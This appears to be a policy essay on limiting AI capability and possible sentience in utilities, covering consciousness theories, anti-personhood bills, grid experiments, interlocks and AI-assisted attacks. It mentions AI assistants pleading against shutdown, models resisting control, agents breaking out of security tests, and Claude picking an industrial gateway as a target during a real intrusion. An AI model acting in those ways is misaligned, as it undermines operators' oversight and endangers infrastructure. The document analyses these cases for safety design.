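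- **Agency**, in the report's basic definition, means pursuing goals through interaction with an environment, according to *Agency in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025). The indicator itself asks for more, including learning from feedback.

The next table applies them to the simple pump controller and to an agent built on a large language model.

| Indicator | Pump controller | Language-model agent |
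|---|---|---|
| Recurrent processing | Remembers whether the pump is on, but never goes back over a reading | Signals pass one way through the model's layers, though each word it writes becomes input for the next |
| Global workspace | None, since it has no specialists to connect | Researchers have found something similar in at least one model |
| Agency | Pursues a water level but learns nothing | Learned from feedback in training and can pursue a task over many steps |

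The pump controller meets the basic definition of an agent, but so does a toilet cistern, which is a good reason to require learning as well.

The assessment of language models has changed since 2023. Simon and Long explain that the 2023 team looked for a workspace in the residual stream, the running set of numbers that each layer of a model reads and adds to. The models failed under either way of defining the specialists. If each layer counts as a specialist, later layers cannot send anything back to earlier ones. If the specialists are spread over many layers, nothing separates them from the workspace. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the 2023 assessment did not consider agents.

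In July 2026, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* reported that a structure resembling a workspace had emerged in Claude during training, without anyone designing it. Researchers found it by looking for internal patterns that make the model more likely to say a particular word later. In one experiment, they gave Claude a passage in Spanish and replaced its internal pattern for "Spanish" with the one for "French". Claude then said that the passage was in French and named Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in that language. But when they asked it to continue the passage, it did so in fluent Spanish, apparently because routine writing does not use the workspace.

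Experts disagree about what this means. Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the neuroscientific version of the workspace theory, hold with their colleagues in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) that being conscious of something just means that it has entered the workspace. They see many of the ingredients of consciousness in Claude, but also important gaps. For instance, it has no body that could send it signals of pleasure or pain, and no lasting memory of past conversations.

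In another commentary in the same collection, Butlin, Long and two co-authors are more cautious. They accept that some of Claude's internal patterns are available for reasoning and report, but want more evidence that these form a single workspace. They also distinguish this availability from felt experience, which may require something more. For example, a person can think a badly worded fault report is bad without feeling bad about it.

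Klein and Barron's theory of experience could matter more for infrastructure AI than for chatbots. They argue that experience arises when a system combines information about its body, its surroundings and its aims in order to act. An agent that runs a waterworks might combine the temperature of its own motors, the level of the reservoir and the day's targets. It is unclear whether a pump motor counts as part of a body, but the agent would be a slightly better candidate for sentience than a program that only chats.

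### Turning the checklist into a ban

A regulator would have trouble turning the indicators into a rule, because the list sets no threshold. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) reports that the 2023 team found no AI system with more than a few of the 14. A ban on systems with all 14 would therefore have affected nothing, while a ban on systems with any of them could outlaw ordinary load forecasters, many of which use recurrent networks. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) avoids a single cutoff by matching different patterns of evidence to different duties of protection. That is sensible for deciding how to treat a system, but a utility still wouldn't know which systems it may buy.

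The pump controller is easy to check for compliance because an engineer can read the whole program. A small model with a published design would also be fairly easy to check. A large language model is much harder, because a workspace can emerge even if the supplier didn't intend it, and finding it requires access to the model's internal activity.

Removing the workspace would also make the AI less capable. When Anthropic's researchers deleted its contents, Claude still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions, but its performance on multi-step reasoning fell to almost zero. A capability ceiling that prevented such reasoning might therefore prevent a workspace too, though only as a side effect, and it would not address the indicators from other theories. Hoel warns that language models can sometimes repair themselves after researchers remove a part, so an inspector would have to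 make sure that the workspace had not moved elsewhere in the model.

### Theories about what the machine is made of

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed, looks at the physical machine and not at the program it runs. Its central quantity, Φ (phi), measures how far a system works as a whole. Imagine blocking all the signals that pass from one part of a system to the rest. This may change how much the system's present state reveals about its own past and future. Φ is the size of that change for whichever cut makes the least difference:

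Φ = min over all cuts of *D*(whole system, cut system),

where *D* is the difference the cut makes. In a machine whose signals travel only forwards, someone can "block" the signals from the later parts to the earlier ones without changing anything, because there are none. Its Φ is therefore zero, and according to the theory it has no experience.

Hoel notes that the theory also predicts no consciousness in neural networks run as software on ordinary computers, so under the theory a utility could comply with a ban on conscious AI by using standard chips, however intelligent the software. The theory might count some chips that imitate the brain with physical feedback loops as conscious. It also implies that two relays wired to keep each other on would be very slightly conscious while a chatbot would not be, which critics consider absurd.

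An inspector could not calculate Φ for a real control system, because *n* parts can be divided into two groups in 2^(*n* − 1) − 1 ways, or about 10⁹⁰ ways for 300 parts. But the inspector could check which kind of chip the supplier used, which is much easier than searching a language model for a workspace.

A ban on sentient AI would be easiest to obey if only living things can feel. Seth's *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* questions whether computation is enough for consciousness and considers whether consciousness depends on life. Butlin and his co-authors describe two versions of the biological view. In one, living cells do something that current computer hardware can't reproduce in enough detail. In the other, living cells are necessary for some reason other than the functions they perform.

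Either version would clear every AI system now used in a power station or waterworks. The ban would need only one sentence, forbidding living nerve tissue in the controls. Researchers have trained brain cells in a dish to play the video game Pong, so a supplier might one day offer something similar. An inspector could check for nerve tissue without knowing anything about AI.

A utility doesn't know which view is right. A language-model agent on ordinary chips is a possible concern under the checklist but not under the other two views. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) tries to combine functional and biological theories in one framework. Hoel says estimates from this kind of modelling can range from 1% to 80%, depending on the assumptions.

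### Designing for every theory at once

Hoel's own proposal is to build AI that almost no theory could classify as conscious. The simplest example is a lookup table, which finds an input in a list and gives the output written beside it. The pump controller is so simple that its whole program fits in one:

| Water level | Pump now | Command |
|---|---|---|
| Below 2 metres | Off | Start |
| Below 2 metres | On | Keep running |
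| 2 to 4 metres | Off | Stay off |
| 2 to 4 metres | On | Keep running |
| Above 4 metres | Off | Stay off |
| Above 4 metres | On | Stop |

Internally, this system only finds the right row, so its behaviour is the only possible basis for considering it conscious. Hoel argues that theories of consciousness based only on behaviour fail. They can't be tested properly, because the same behaviour is used both to make the prediction and to check it. They also have trouble accounting for people who are dreaming or completely paralysed, who can have rich experiences while doing almost nothing.

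Engineers could make other systems more like a lookup table. If each of the vibration model's twelve sensors could give one of ten values, a complete table would have 10¹² rows and, at one byte per row, would fit on a one-terabyte disk. With 100 values per sensor, it would have 10²⁴ rows, which is far too many to store. A table for a language model would be even less practical, since it would need a row for every possible message.

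For large models, Hoel suggests partial measures, such as training a shallower network to imitate a deep one or replacing some of the calculations with lookup tables. Other measures would break up whatever might unify an experience, or remove the features that popular theories of consciousness require. Hoel acknowledges that these changes could make a model less accurate or more expensive to run, and that some consciousness might remain and leave people overconfident. This is still a research programme, and a utility can't buy a language model built this way.

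*How to Navigate Uncertainty About AI Consciousness* (2026) recommends the narrower goal of avoiding valence, the good or bad quality of an experience, which builders could pursue without deciding whether a system is conscious. This fits the proposal well, because valence separates sentience from mere consciousness. Hoel objects that without an established theory, engineers know much less about how to prevent particular feelings than about how to make consciousness in general unlikely. The objection is strong for language models, but it hardly matters for a pump controller, which gives no reason to worry under either approach.

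### Who wants to avoid sentient AI, and why

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger proposed the strictest policy in *Artificial suffering* (2021), a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create consciousness in non-living machines or knowingly risks doing so. He mainly fears that conscious machines could multiply suffering on an enormous scale, since anyone can copy software. *Questioning the Moratorium on Synthetic Phenomenology* (2024) argues that his case for the moratorium, as he states it, rests on a category error.

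The reach of Metzinger's rule would depend largely on the word "knowingly". A company isn't knowingly risking consciousness under any of the main views when it trains a vibration model, but it might be when it trains a large language model, now that a workspace has appeared in one without anybody planning it. The rule could therefore stop the supply of new language models to utilities without restricting the models that monitor machinery.

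For a different reason, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson reached a similar conclusion about what to build. In a 2010 essay provocatively titled *Robots Should Be Slaves*, she argued that people design robots and are responsible for them, so they should not make robots to which they would owe anything. She also argued that treating machines as persons would take time and concern away from real people, and could let owners blame machines for their own actions.

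Bryson also helped write a set of British principles that treat robots as tools whose nature should be clear to users. Prescott, in *Robots are not just tools*, objects that the distinction between real and artificial psychological capacities may be baseless. If so, calling a robot a tool would not settle what people owe it. But Bryson's advice is still useful to a water company, which has no reason to want a pump with interests.

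In 2023 the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel proposed that AI systems should not confuse users about their sentience or moral status. Under this rule, a control-room assistant that feels nothing should not beg an engineer to leave it switched on, and a company should not train a system that might be sentient to appear non-sentient. The first part is easy to apply, since a tester can threaten to shut the assistant down and read its reply. The second part is harder because nobody yet knows how to tell whether a system is sentient.

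In a September 2025 essay, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, warned that people could become attached to AI that seems conscious and campaign for its rights. In 2026 he extended the warning to "model welfare", the effort to protect whatever interests AI models may have. He argues that models will be very hard to control if companies train them to believe that their welfare matters. This resembles Hoel's argument about beliefs and has the same gap, because a model can resist control without believing anything about its welfare.

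Anthropic has described its model's moral status as "deeply uncertain", according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). The company says its workspace experiments don't show that Claude can have experiences, and that it is unclear whether any experiment could prove this either way. If a utility insisted on a guarantee of non-sentience, Anthropic could not give one without contradicting its stated position.

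### Declaring a system non-sentient

Some American legislators have proposed declaring AI systems non-sentient by law. Ohio's House Bill 469 (Ohio General Assembly, *H. B. No. 469*) would do this and deny them legal personhood, meaning the ability to hold rights and duties of their own. The Missouri House of Representatives' *HB 1746* summarises a similar bill, the "AI Non-Sentience and Responsibility Act", which would also prevent AI systems from marrying.

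Between 2022 and September 2026, legislators in 12 states introduced bills against AI personhood, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee enacted theirs. The early bills were mostly meant to deny rights to animals and natural features such as rivers, and AI was added almost as an afterthought. Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a bill on AI in March 2026 by 94 votes to 2.

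The sponsors have given religious and practical reasons. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, cites the doctrine that only humans are made in God's image. Oklahoma's sponsor wants to stop companies from blaming accidents on their AI. The practical reason is a good one for infrastructure. If an AI opens the wrong breaker and injures a repair crew, the crew's families should be able to sue a company with money and insurance.

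But a state can keep companies liable without ruling on whether machines can feel. The Regulatory Review points out that none of the bills includes an expiry date or a scientific review. It also cites a survey of 582 AI researchers, whose median estimate was a 25–30% chance that AI would have some form of inner experience within a decade. The United Kingdom took a more flexible approach to animal sentience, through a standing committee that advises Parliament as the science develops.

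A legal declaration that AI is non-sentient changes how courts treat a machine, but not the machine itself. It could also defeat a ban on sentient infrastructure AI. If Ohio passed its bill and then required that no AI in a power station be sentient, every system would comply because the law would already have declared it non-sentient. Suppliers would have no legal reason to design anything differently.

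Training a model to deny that it has feelings is no better. A supplier could do this in an afternoon, and the denial would be better evidence of how the model was trained than of whether it has feelings. Hoel cites research in which changing what models say about their own consciousness also affected their answers on animal consciousness and religion.

A water company that wants to reduce the chance of sentience in its systems can ask for features that an inspector can see. It could require that pumps and valves run on fixed logic or small one-way models, with no living tissue and no chips that imitate the brain's feedback loops. It could ask the supplier of the language model that reads fault reports to disclose any tests for a workspace or for signs of good and bad feeling. It could also require that this assistant never plead for its life. These measures wouldn't prove that the assistant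 feels nothing, but the pump and valve controls would be about as unlikely to suffer as any machine.

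## What would a ceiling cost in safety and performance?

An AI system that runs pumps or power lines can do its job only if the ceiling is no lower than the ability the job requires. If a job needs at least *fᵢ* of some ability and the rule allows at most *cᵢ*, then *fᵢ* ≤ *cᵢ* must hold for every ability the job needs. This condition is very hard to meet if every ability is limited to a child's level. It is easier to meet if only general abilities are capped, though how much easier depends on the job.

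| Job | Least the system must do | General ability it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Finding leaks | Notice unusual flow or pressure anywhere in the network | None |
| Balancing a grid | Forecast demand and choose among thousands of possible changes | Planning, but only about the grid |
| Responding to a cascading fault | Disconnect the right equipment in time, even if some readings are wrong | Little for familiar faults, a lot for unfamiliar ones |

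### Leaks and cooling

A steady flow of water into a residential street at three in the morning suggests a leak, because few people use water then. A model trained on each district's normal flow can flag unusual patterns. *Getting AI into infrastructure* (Chatterjee, 2026) repeats a Siemens figure that water losses at the Swedish utility VA SYD fell from 10% to 8% after it trained AI to monitor 2,000 kilometres of pipe this way. Siemens sells this kind of software, so the figure may overstate the benefit. A leak-detection model like this has no general abilities, so a cap on them would not affect it.

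Controlling equipment takes more skill than watching it. Some of the best evidence from real machinery comes from cooling large buildings, which is fairly similar to running a pumping station. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes adapting a method from Google's data centres to two other sites, a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. At each site, the AI and the existing rule-based controller alternated daily for three months. The comparison excluded the first two hours after each handover and covered only hours with similar weather and demand. The AI used 9% less energy at the university and 13% less at the other site, and kept people just as comfortable.

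Every five minutes, this AI read 50 measurements and chose 12 settings. It compared about 100,000 combinations, discarded those predicted to break a limit, and usually picked the one with the lowest predicted energy use. The settings could never go outside 59 fixed limits, and the building's own control system checked each command again. No child could do this job, so limiting every ability to a child's level would lose the entire energy saving. A cap on general abilities would sacrifice nothing, since the AI can only manage cooling.

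*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that these were two field trials, not a broad rollout. It also does not count Google's data-centre cooling as a confirmed case of reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that the controller used it. The savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, probably because the equipment was already running near its limit, which left the AI few choices. More intelligence would not have helped much in those conditions either.

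### Running a power grid

Grid operators have to match supply to demand and keep every line from overheating. When a line is overloaded, they can pay power plants to change their output, or they can switch connections at a substation to reroute the power. Switching is much cheaper, but there are too many combinations for a person to try them all.

Since 2019, researchers have run competitions in which AI agents do this on a simulated grid. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, where agents ran a network for a week at a time and could choose from more than 70,000 switching actions every five minutes. On one track, an opponent kept cutting heavily loaded lines. On the other, agents had to cope with mixes of renewable and conventional power that they had not trained on.

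An agent scored 0 if it did no better than leaving the grid alone, 80 if it got through the week without a blackout, and up to 100 if it also cut costs. A team from the Chinese technology company Baidu won both tracks, with averages of 59.26 and 51.06 over 24 weeks. There were nine weeks on the first track and seven on the second that no agent got through.

Baidu's agent was a neural network with a few million weights, far fewer than a large language model has. A hand-written program took second place on the renewables track, scoring 49.32 by testing a list of 200 promising actions in a simulator. Such a program has almost no generality, so the low scores don't seem to be caused by a lack of general intelligence.

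Later agents have done much better on a smaller grid. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, used a standard test network with 14 substations and 20 lines, and measured how much of a run of 8,064 time steps each agent survived:

| Agent | Share of the run survived |
|---|---|
| A basic learning agent | 1.1% |
| Doing nothing | 10.5% |
| The best agent that reacts without looking ahead | 91.8% |
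| An agent that looks ahead | 92.8% |
| The same agent with a simpler goal | 98.4% |

The best agent is modelled on AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo that also plays chess. Before acting, it tries out sequences of actions in a simulator. Looking ahead matters on a grid because a switching action that relieves one line now may overload another in ten minutes.

A cap on "planning" would therefore need careful wording, because a clause that banned all planning would exclude the best performer in the table, an agent that plans well but only about power lines. Its result still falls short of what a real grid needs. An average of 98.4% means that some runs ended early, and real transmission networks have thousands of nodes. Zetto and colleagues conclude that a reliable controller needs rules from power engineers as well as learning.

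### When a fault spreads

The gap between the intelligence the job needs and the most a cap allows is smallest in an emergency. The fastest part of the response is the easiest to cap, because simple relays handle it. The harder part is deciding what else to switch off to keep the problem from spreading.

An agent that acts every five minutes, as in the 2020 competition, could have acted only once or twice during the main seven minutes of the 2003 cascade, but about twelve times in the hour before, while lines were sagging into trees. A narrow planner could have done a lot of good in that hour if it had received correct readings.

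It might not have received them. FirstEnergy's alarm software had failed, and a planner that trusted the same data could have been as badly informed as the staff. An experienced operator who gets a call from puzzled staff at a neighbouring utility may work out that the screen is wrong. A cap on general abilities would keep weak the skills this takes, which are language, a sense of what other people know, and a willingness to doubt the instruments.

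The competition partly supports this worry. On the renewables track, the only two weeks in which every agent failed had the highest shares of renewable power, about 27% and 32%. The agents had trained on shares of 10–30%, so 32% was only slightly above their training range.

A ceiling reduces safety and performance in unfamiliar emergencies unless a person supplies the general intelligence that the AI lacks. Control room operators do this now, and Marot and colleagues expect AI to assist them instead of replacing them. The loss would grow if utilities cut their staff and came to rely on the AI alone.

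### What the large estimates assume

The International Energy Agency, an intergovernmental body that advises on energy policy, estimates in *AI for energy optimisation and innovation* that AI could free up to 175 gigawatts of capacity on existing power lines, nearly three times the demand that the 2003 blackout cut off. AI could also save power plants up to $110 billion a year in fuel and other costs by 2035. ITPro's *AI will chew through the same amount of energy as Japan* reports the agency's estimate that AI fault detection could make outages 30–50% shorter, which would reduce a two-hour power cut to between 60 and 84 minutes.

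These are estimates of potential gains, and the figures for capacity and savings assume that companies adopt AI widely and overcome many of the present barriers. The agency counted only uses of AI that already existed, and most of the gain seems to come from narrow jobs, such as finding a fault from voltage readings. Another is combining weather forecasts with readings from a power line to raise its limit for a few hours, since the line can safely carry more when cold, windy air cools it. A cap on general abilities would probably leave most of these benefits intact, though the estimates don't cover what more general AI might add later.

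However, the cap could indirectly delay the narrow tools it is supposed to allow. In a survey of energy companies for the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the biggest barrier to using AI was a lack of digital skills, and fragmented data was another. A general-purpose model can help with both, by explaining a forecasting method to an engineer or writing a program to clean up ten years of pump records. A cap that covered office work as well as the control room would take this help away.

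### Attackers face no ceiling

A cap may make infrastructure easier to attack if the attackers don't obey it. A water company, for example, would have to use weak AI while criminals and foreign governments use the strongest they can get.

Attackers are already using AI against utilities. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026) says that by November the agency had responded to numerous incidents at American public bodies and infrastructure organisations involving tools that let language-model agents carry out stages of a break-in. The tools use the same techniques and look for the same weaknesses as earlier attacks, but they work faster and try more targets. Hindustan Times' *FBI warns AI helping hackers automate attacks on US targets* reports that on December 5 the FBI warned of similar campaigns, which had run since at least October with limited human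 involvement.

Some attackers target the machinery itself. In August the US National Security Agency (NSA, 2026) and other agencies warned about AI-written attack scripts that were disguised as monitoring tools and aimed at a family of Siemens controllers used in energy, water treatment and other industries. The activity so far has mainly been scouting and testing, with no confirmed destructive attacks, according to the Center for Infrastructure Security in the Era of AI's *U.S. Agencies Warn of Hackers Actively Attacking Siemens S7 PLCs*.

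WaterWorld's *Cyberattackers used AI to map pathways into water utility OT systems* describes an intrusion, analysed by the security company Dragos, at the water utility that serves Monterrey, Mexico. The attackers used Claude and GPT models to write tools and steal passwords. Claude identified a gateway to the industrial equipment as a promising target without being told to look for one, but the attempt to get through it failed. Although Dragos sells protection against such attacks, it also found that the AI had sped up known methods and invented none.

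Speed is a serious problem for defenders. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) reports that an intruder with these tools can go from first entry to stealing data in minutes. Florian Roth, a researcher at the security company Nextron Systems, says an alert may take seconds but the decision to shut down a production system can still take an hour.

All this supports strong defences more than it supports clever controllers. According to Wastewater Digest's *Federal agencies warn of active cyber threat to Siemens PLCs*, the people targeting Siemens equipment were trying to read and change the controllers' memory, settings and ladder logic. Once an attacker can overwrite a controller's program, the intelligence of the old program no longer matters.

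Simple equipment can even be an advantage. In late July, Minnesota reported at least 30 cyber incidents involving water systems over two days, according to Khaleej Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked* (2026). It is unclear whether the attackers used AI. Wastewater Digest credits manual operation with keeping the systems safe, which would have been much harder if the pumps could not run without software.

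### Strong AI outside the plant

A utility can also use strong AI for defence without letting it run anything. The supplier of a pump controller could give a copy of the controller's software to a capable model in a separate laboratory and ask it to find flaws. Engineers would check each reported flaw, then write, test and install a fix, and the controller in the plant would stay simple.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) does something like this for government software. Its Project DROMOS uses the most advanced AI to search government code and found hundreds of potential issues in a pilot, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. Someone still has to work out which of them are real. The NCSC's forecast of AI threats up to 2027 suggests that this is the right kind of work to do, because the NCSC expects the most significant development to be AI that helps people find and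 exploit software flaws, and defenders can look for the same flaws first.

The arrangement has weak points. Many plants can't install a fix until their next planned shutdown, which may be months away, and until then the list of flaws would be very valuable to a thief. The laboratory would also need strict isolation, because agents in security tests have broken out and attacked real companies.

It also doesn't deal with an intruder who is already inside. The utility needs something in the plant that can respond to an intruder within seconds. A narrow model could do part of this by learning which devices normally communicate with each other and cutting off a laptop that suddenly starts sending commands to every pump. It would sometimes cut off an engineer doing legitimate work, so the pumps would have to keep running safely without the connection.

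On balance, the attacker objection is a strong argument against a cap that covers a utility's security team but a weak one against a cap that covers its controllers. Roth himself advises organisations to remove every port, plug-in and supplier connection they can't justify, and a general-purpose assistant with access to the controls would be hard to justify.

### Does greater ability bring greater reliability?

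The grid experiments partly support a common assumption among opponents of a cap, that a more capable system is also more dependable. The best agent in Zetto and colleagues' comparison also had the most consistent results, with a standard deviation of 515 time steps, compared with 1,372 for the best agent that only reacted.

But the improvement came from making the agent better at one job, and in some respects simpler. It didn't need to know anything about the world beyond the grid. When an agent saw only how heavily each line was loaded, it learned faster and more steadily than one that saw everything the simulator could report, and it kept the grid running slightly longer. The single goal of keeping the grid running also worked much better than a complicated formula that combined several aims.

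A model can also score well on tests and still be unreliable. Luo and colleagues found that their cooling model sometimes predicted energy use accurately while ignoring the settings it was supposed to choose. The old controller had nearly always used the same settings, so the model could fit past data using only things like the weather. If it had been put in charge of the plant, it could not have predicted the effects of its own choices. The engineers caught this by changing one setting at a time and checking whether the predictions changed as an expert would expect.

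The main danger with language models is that they may guess when they don't know the answer. A model can become more capable without becoming more accurate. In *A Definition of AGI*, GPT-5 had a much higher total score than GPT-4 but was no better at recalling facts accurately.

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions that staff ask, and gives a wrong guess for a share *g* of the rest. Its rate of wrong answers is

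(1 − *k*)*g*.

A model that can answer 80% of questions and guesses wrongly on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers in every 100. One that can answer only 70% but guesses wrongly on 5% of the rest gives 1.5. The second model is less capable, but most engineers would prefer it, because when it can't answer it nearly always reports that, and they can look in the manual.

The formula also shows that a ceiling could increase wrong answers. If *g* stays at 10% and a cap on knowledge lowers *k* from 90% to 50%, wrong answers rise from 1% to 5%. A utility that limits what its assistant knows should also set a maximum for *g*. It can measure *g* with questions about its own plant, including a few that have no answer, such as one about the pressure rating of a valve that doesn't exist.

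### Who pays, and what operators would rather buy

For jobs near the machinery, operators may lose little under a cap. Chatterjee notes that a forecasting or fault-detecting model may solve an equipment problem more simply than a large language model. It is also cheap to run, so a utility has reasons to choose it even without a cap.

The incentive to use general-purpose models is stronger in advice, planning and office work. Millions of customers share the cost of developing a chatbot, whereas a model for one type of pump may have only a few hundred buyers. The chatbot also works on the first day, without years of tidy records or a data scientist. In May, CISA (2026) and its foreign partners observed that organisations were increasingly putting AI agents into mission-critical environments. Thapa and colleagues argue that infrastructure companies are adopting such systems faster than anyone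 is learning to check them.

Repeated testing is likely to be the largest expense of a cap, and most of the benefit would go to people other than the utility that pays for it. If a failure blacks out a region, the utility pays for repairs and perhaps some compensation, but shops, hospitals and households bear most of the loss. Suppose testing costs $200,000 a year and prevents an average of $500,000 in damage a year, a fifth of which the utility would have paid. The tests are worthwhile for society, but the utility spends $200,000 to save itself $100,000. It will probably not run them unless a regulator requires it to or lets it add the cost to customers' bills.

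Small utilities would find this testing hardest. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, who runs the security company iCounter, describes a water utility where one person looks after everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers. Watters sells security services, but his description is believable, and someone in that job won't spend 40 hours trying to make an assistant misbehave. A national laboratory could test each product once and publish the result so that small utilities wouldn't have to repeat the work. Each utility would still have to check that its own tools and connections matched the tested version.

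Spending on security is already too low. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that organisations had for decades "got away with doing tech on the cheap", according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*. A cap could make a plant less safe if it used up money that would otherwise pay for replacing old controllers or weak passwords.

Staff also have incentives to get around a ceiling. If the approved assistant can't make sense of a fault report, an engineer may paste the report into a chatbot on a personal phone. Thapa and colleagues call this shadow AI, meaning AI that employees use without approval or records. The utility would then formally comply with the ceiling while its staff took advice from a model without one, and nobody would have a log of that advice.

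## What do engineers and regulators limit instead?

Engineers had to make dangerous machinery safe long before anyone put AI in it. They usually restrict what a controller can make the equipment do, and require the parts that prevent accidents to be highly reliable. They rarely ask how intelligent the controller is. Government rules for AI in infrastructure mostly follow the same approach.

### Functional safety

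Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment that must act correctly to prevent harm. Its main international standard is IEC 61508, and many industries base their own standards on it. Engineers begin with a hazard, such as a water tank overflowing into a room full of electrical equipment. If the risk is too high, they specify a safety function to reduce it, such as closing the inlet valve when the water reaches a certain height. They then give that function a safety integrity level (SIL) from 1 to 4, depending on how much it has to reduce the risk.

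Each level limits dangerous failures. Engineers express the limit as failures per hour for a function that works all the time, and as the chance of failure when needed for one that seldom has to act.

| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Chance of failing when needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
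| 4 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 |

At its strictest, level 4 allows about one dangerous failure in 100,000 years. Each of the four levels sets a minimum reliability, which a simple switch can meet more easily than a clever computer can.

Machine learning is far from meeting these figures. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which is about railways, says that AI models typically aim for 80–99% accuracy. It says railways do not yet use AI for jobs such as detecting obstacles on the track because these require higher integrity levels. Many mistakes are harmless, so accuracy and integrity levels are not directly comparable, but the gap is too wide for this to matter much. A model that checks one camera image a second with 99% accuracy makes 36 mistakes an hour. Even if only one mistake in a million were dangerous, the model would not meet level 1.

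Developers of ordinary safety software try to reach the required level by following strict design and testing methods. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains that this is not enough for machine learning because a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. A faultless design process can therefore still produce a model that behaves dangerously.

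The standard is changing to take account of AI. According to The 61508 Association's *Standards Development*, the second edition is still current and the third should appear in early 2027. The draft, which the British standards body BSI has published for comment, covers AI software that engineers can check with existing safety standards ("class I"). It also covers software that needs additional methods ("class II"), if that software meets extra requirements. Class III is for software that no known method can adequately check, and a large language model would probably belong there. The classes therefore depend on how well engineers can verify the software, not on how intelligent it is.

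### A tank with an interlock

A safety interlock is a separate, simple device that forces equipment into a safe state regardless of the main controller's commands. A microwave oven has one in its door that cuts the power when the door opens, even if the timer is still running.

Suppose an AI controls the valve that fills a water tank, and twice a year it wrongly orders more water into a full tank. A float switch near the top cuts the power to the valve, which then springs shut. The switch fails once in every 1,000 times it is needed, which is on the border between levels 2 and 3. If *d* is the number of wrong orders a year and *p* is the chance that the switch fails, the number of overflows a year is

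*d* × *p* = 2 × 0.001 = 0.002,

or one overflow in 500 years. This is an average, so a company with 500 such tanks should expect about one overflow a year.

The formula does not include the AI's intelligence, which matters only if it changes the number of wrong orders. A brilliant AI and a very simple one will cause equally many overflows if each gives two wrong orders a year. If a cap made the AI worse at its job, so that it gave 20 wrong orders a year, the tank would overflow once in 50 years. The company could instead leave the AI unchanged and buy a switch that fails once in 10,000 times, which would reduce overflows to one in 5,000 years.

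The switch is also much easier to test than the AI. A technician can lift the float by hand and see whether the valve closes. The result stays valid when the supplier updates the AI, because the update does not change the switch.

Even a language model that reasons well may be a poor substitute for an interlock, because it may lack the necessary facts. In *The Limit Is in the Input, Not the Model*, Taukoor, Wang and Shankararaman (2026) asked language models whether to allow commands to industrial machines, such as setting a machine's speed to 100 revolutions per minute. This command is safe if the machine's light curtain, a beam that detects people or objects in its path, is clear, but the machine must stay still if something is blocking the beam.

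The researchers made 15 pairs of cases like this, each with the same command in two situations that required opposite answers. A model that saw only the command could not reliably get both answers right, however intelligent it was, because the two cases looked identical. Adding the safety rules without the state of the machine did not help, and no model got more than one pair right. With both the rules and the state, the four models got 13, 11, 4 and 0 pairs right.

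A short program that applied the rules directly was bound to get all 15 right, because Taukoor and colleagues had used the same rules to work out the correct answers. The language models were small, with 7 to 24 billion weights, and a leading model might well get every pair right. But if engineers can already write the rule down, a simple program can apply it every time, and using a language model only adds a chance of error.

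### A simple controller that takes over

A design often called a Simplex architecture is a less crude way to stop a mistake than cutting the power. A complex controller runs the equipment as long as it stays within a safe range. If the equipment is about to leave that range, a simple controller that engineers have checked thoroughly takes over.

For the tank, the AI might schedule the pumps to use cheap electricity at night. The backup would be the simple controller that starts a pump when the water is below two metres and stops it above four. A separate monitor would switch control between them based on the water level.

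The monitor has to act early enough. Suppose the tank overflows at five metres, the water can rise by at most 0.1 metres a minute, the monitor checks the level once a minute, and the valve takes two minutes to close. The water could rise for three more minutes after it passes the takeover level, so that level can be no higher than

5 − 0.1 × (1 + 2) = 4.7 metres.

To work out how fast the water can rise, an engineer needs to know how fast it can flow through the pipe. Nobody has to predict what the AI will do, because even its worst possible orders cannot make the water rise faster than the pipe allows.

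*Taming Silent Failures* (2025) proposes a similar arrangement for cars. A monitor simple enough for engineers to check mathematically watches an AI component that is too complex to verify, and moves the car into a safe state if it detects a failure. The approach is harder to apply to cars than to the tank, because engineers can't use a single number to detect that an AI has mistaken a cyclist for a lamp post, as they can to detect that a tank is too full.

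The system also needs a safe state to move to. A factory robot arm can stop, but a walking robot that loses power falls over, a difficulty that partly motivates *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026). An aircraft cannot stop in mid-air. Switching off a city's electricity is also unsafe, because hospitals and traffic lights need it. In the 2003 blackout, relays protected individual lines but spread the failure by disconnecting so many of them. A backup controller for a grid has to keep most of the power on, so it is more complicated than a float switch and harder to check.

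### When the interlock is not independent

The 500-year figure assumes that the switch's failures are independent of the AI's mistakes. If the AI and the interlock rely on the same level sensor and it sticks, the AI will order too much water and the interlock will not react. Engineers call this a common-cause failure.

Let β be the share of wrong orders that come with a fault that also disables the interlock. The number of overflows a year is then

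*d*[(1 − β)*p* + β].

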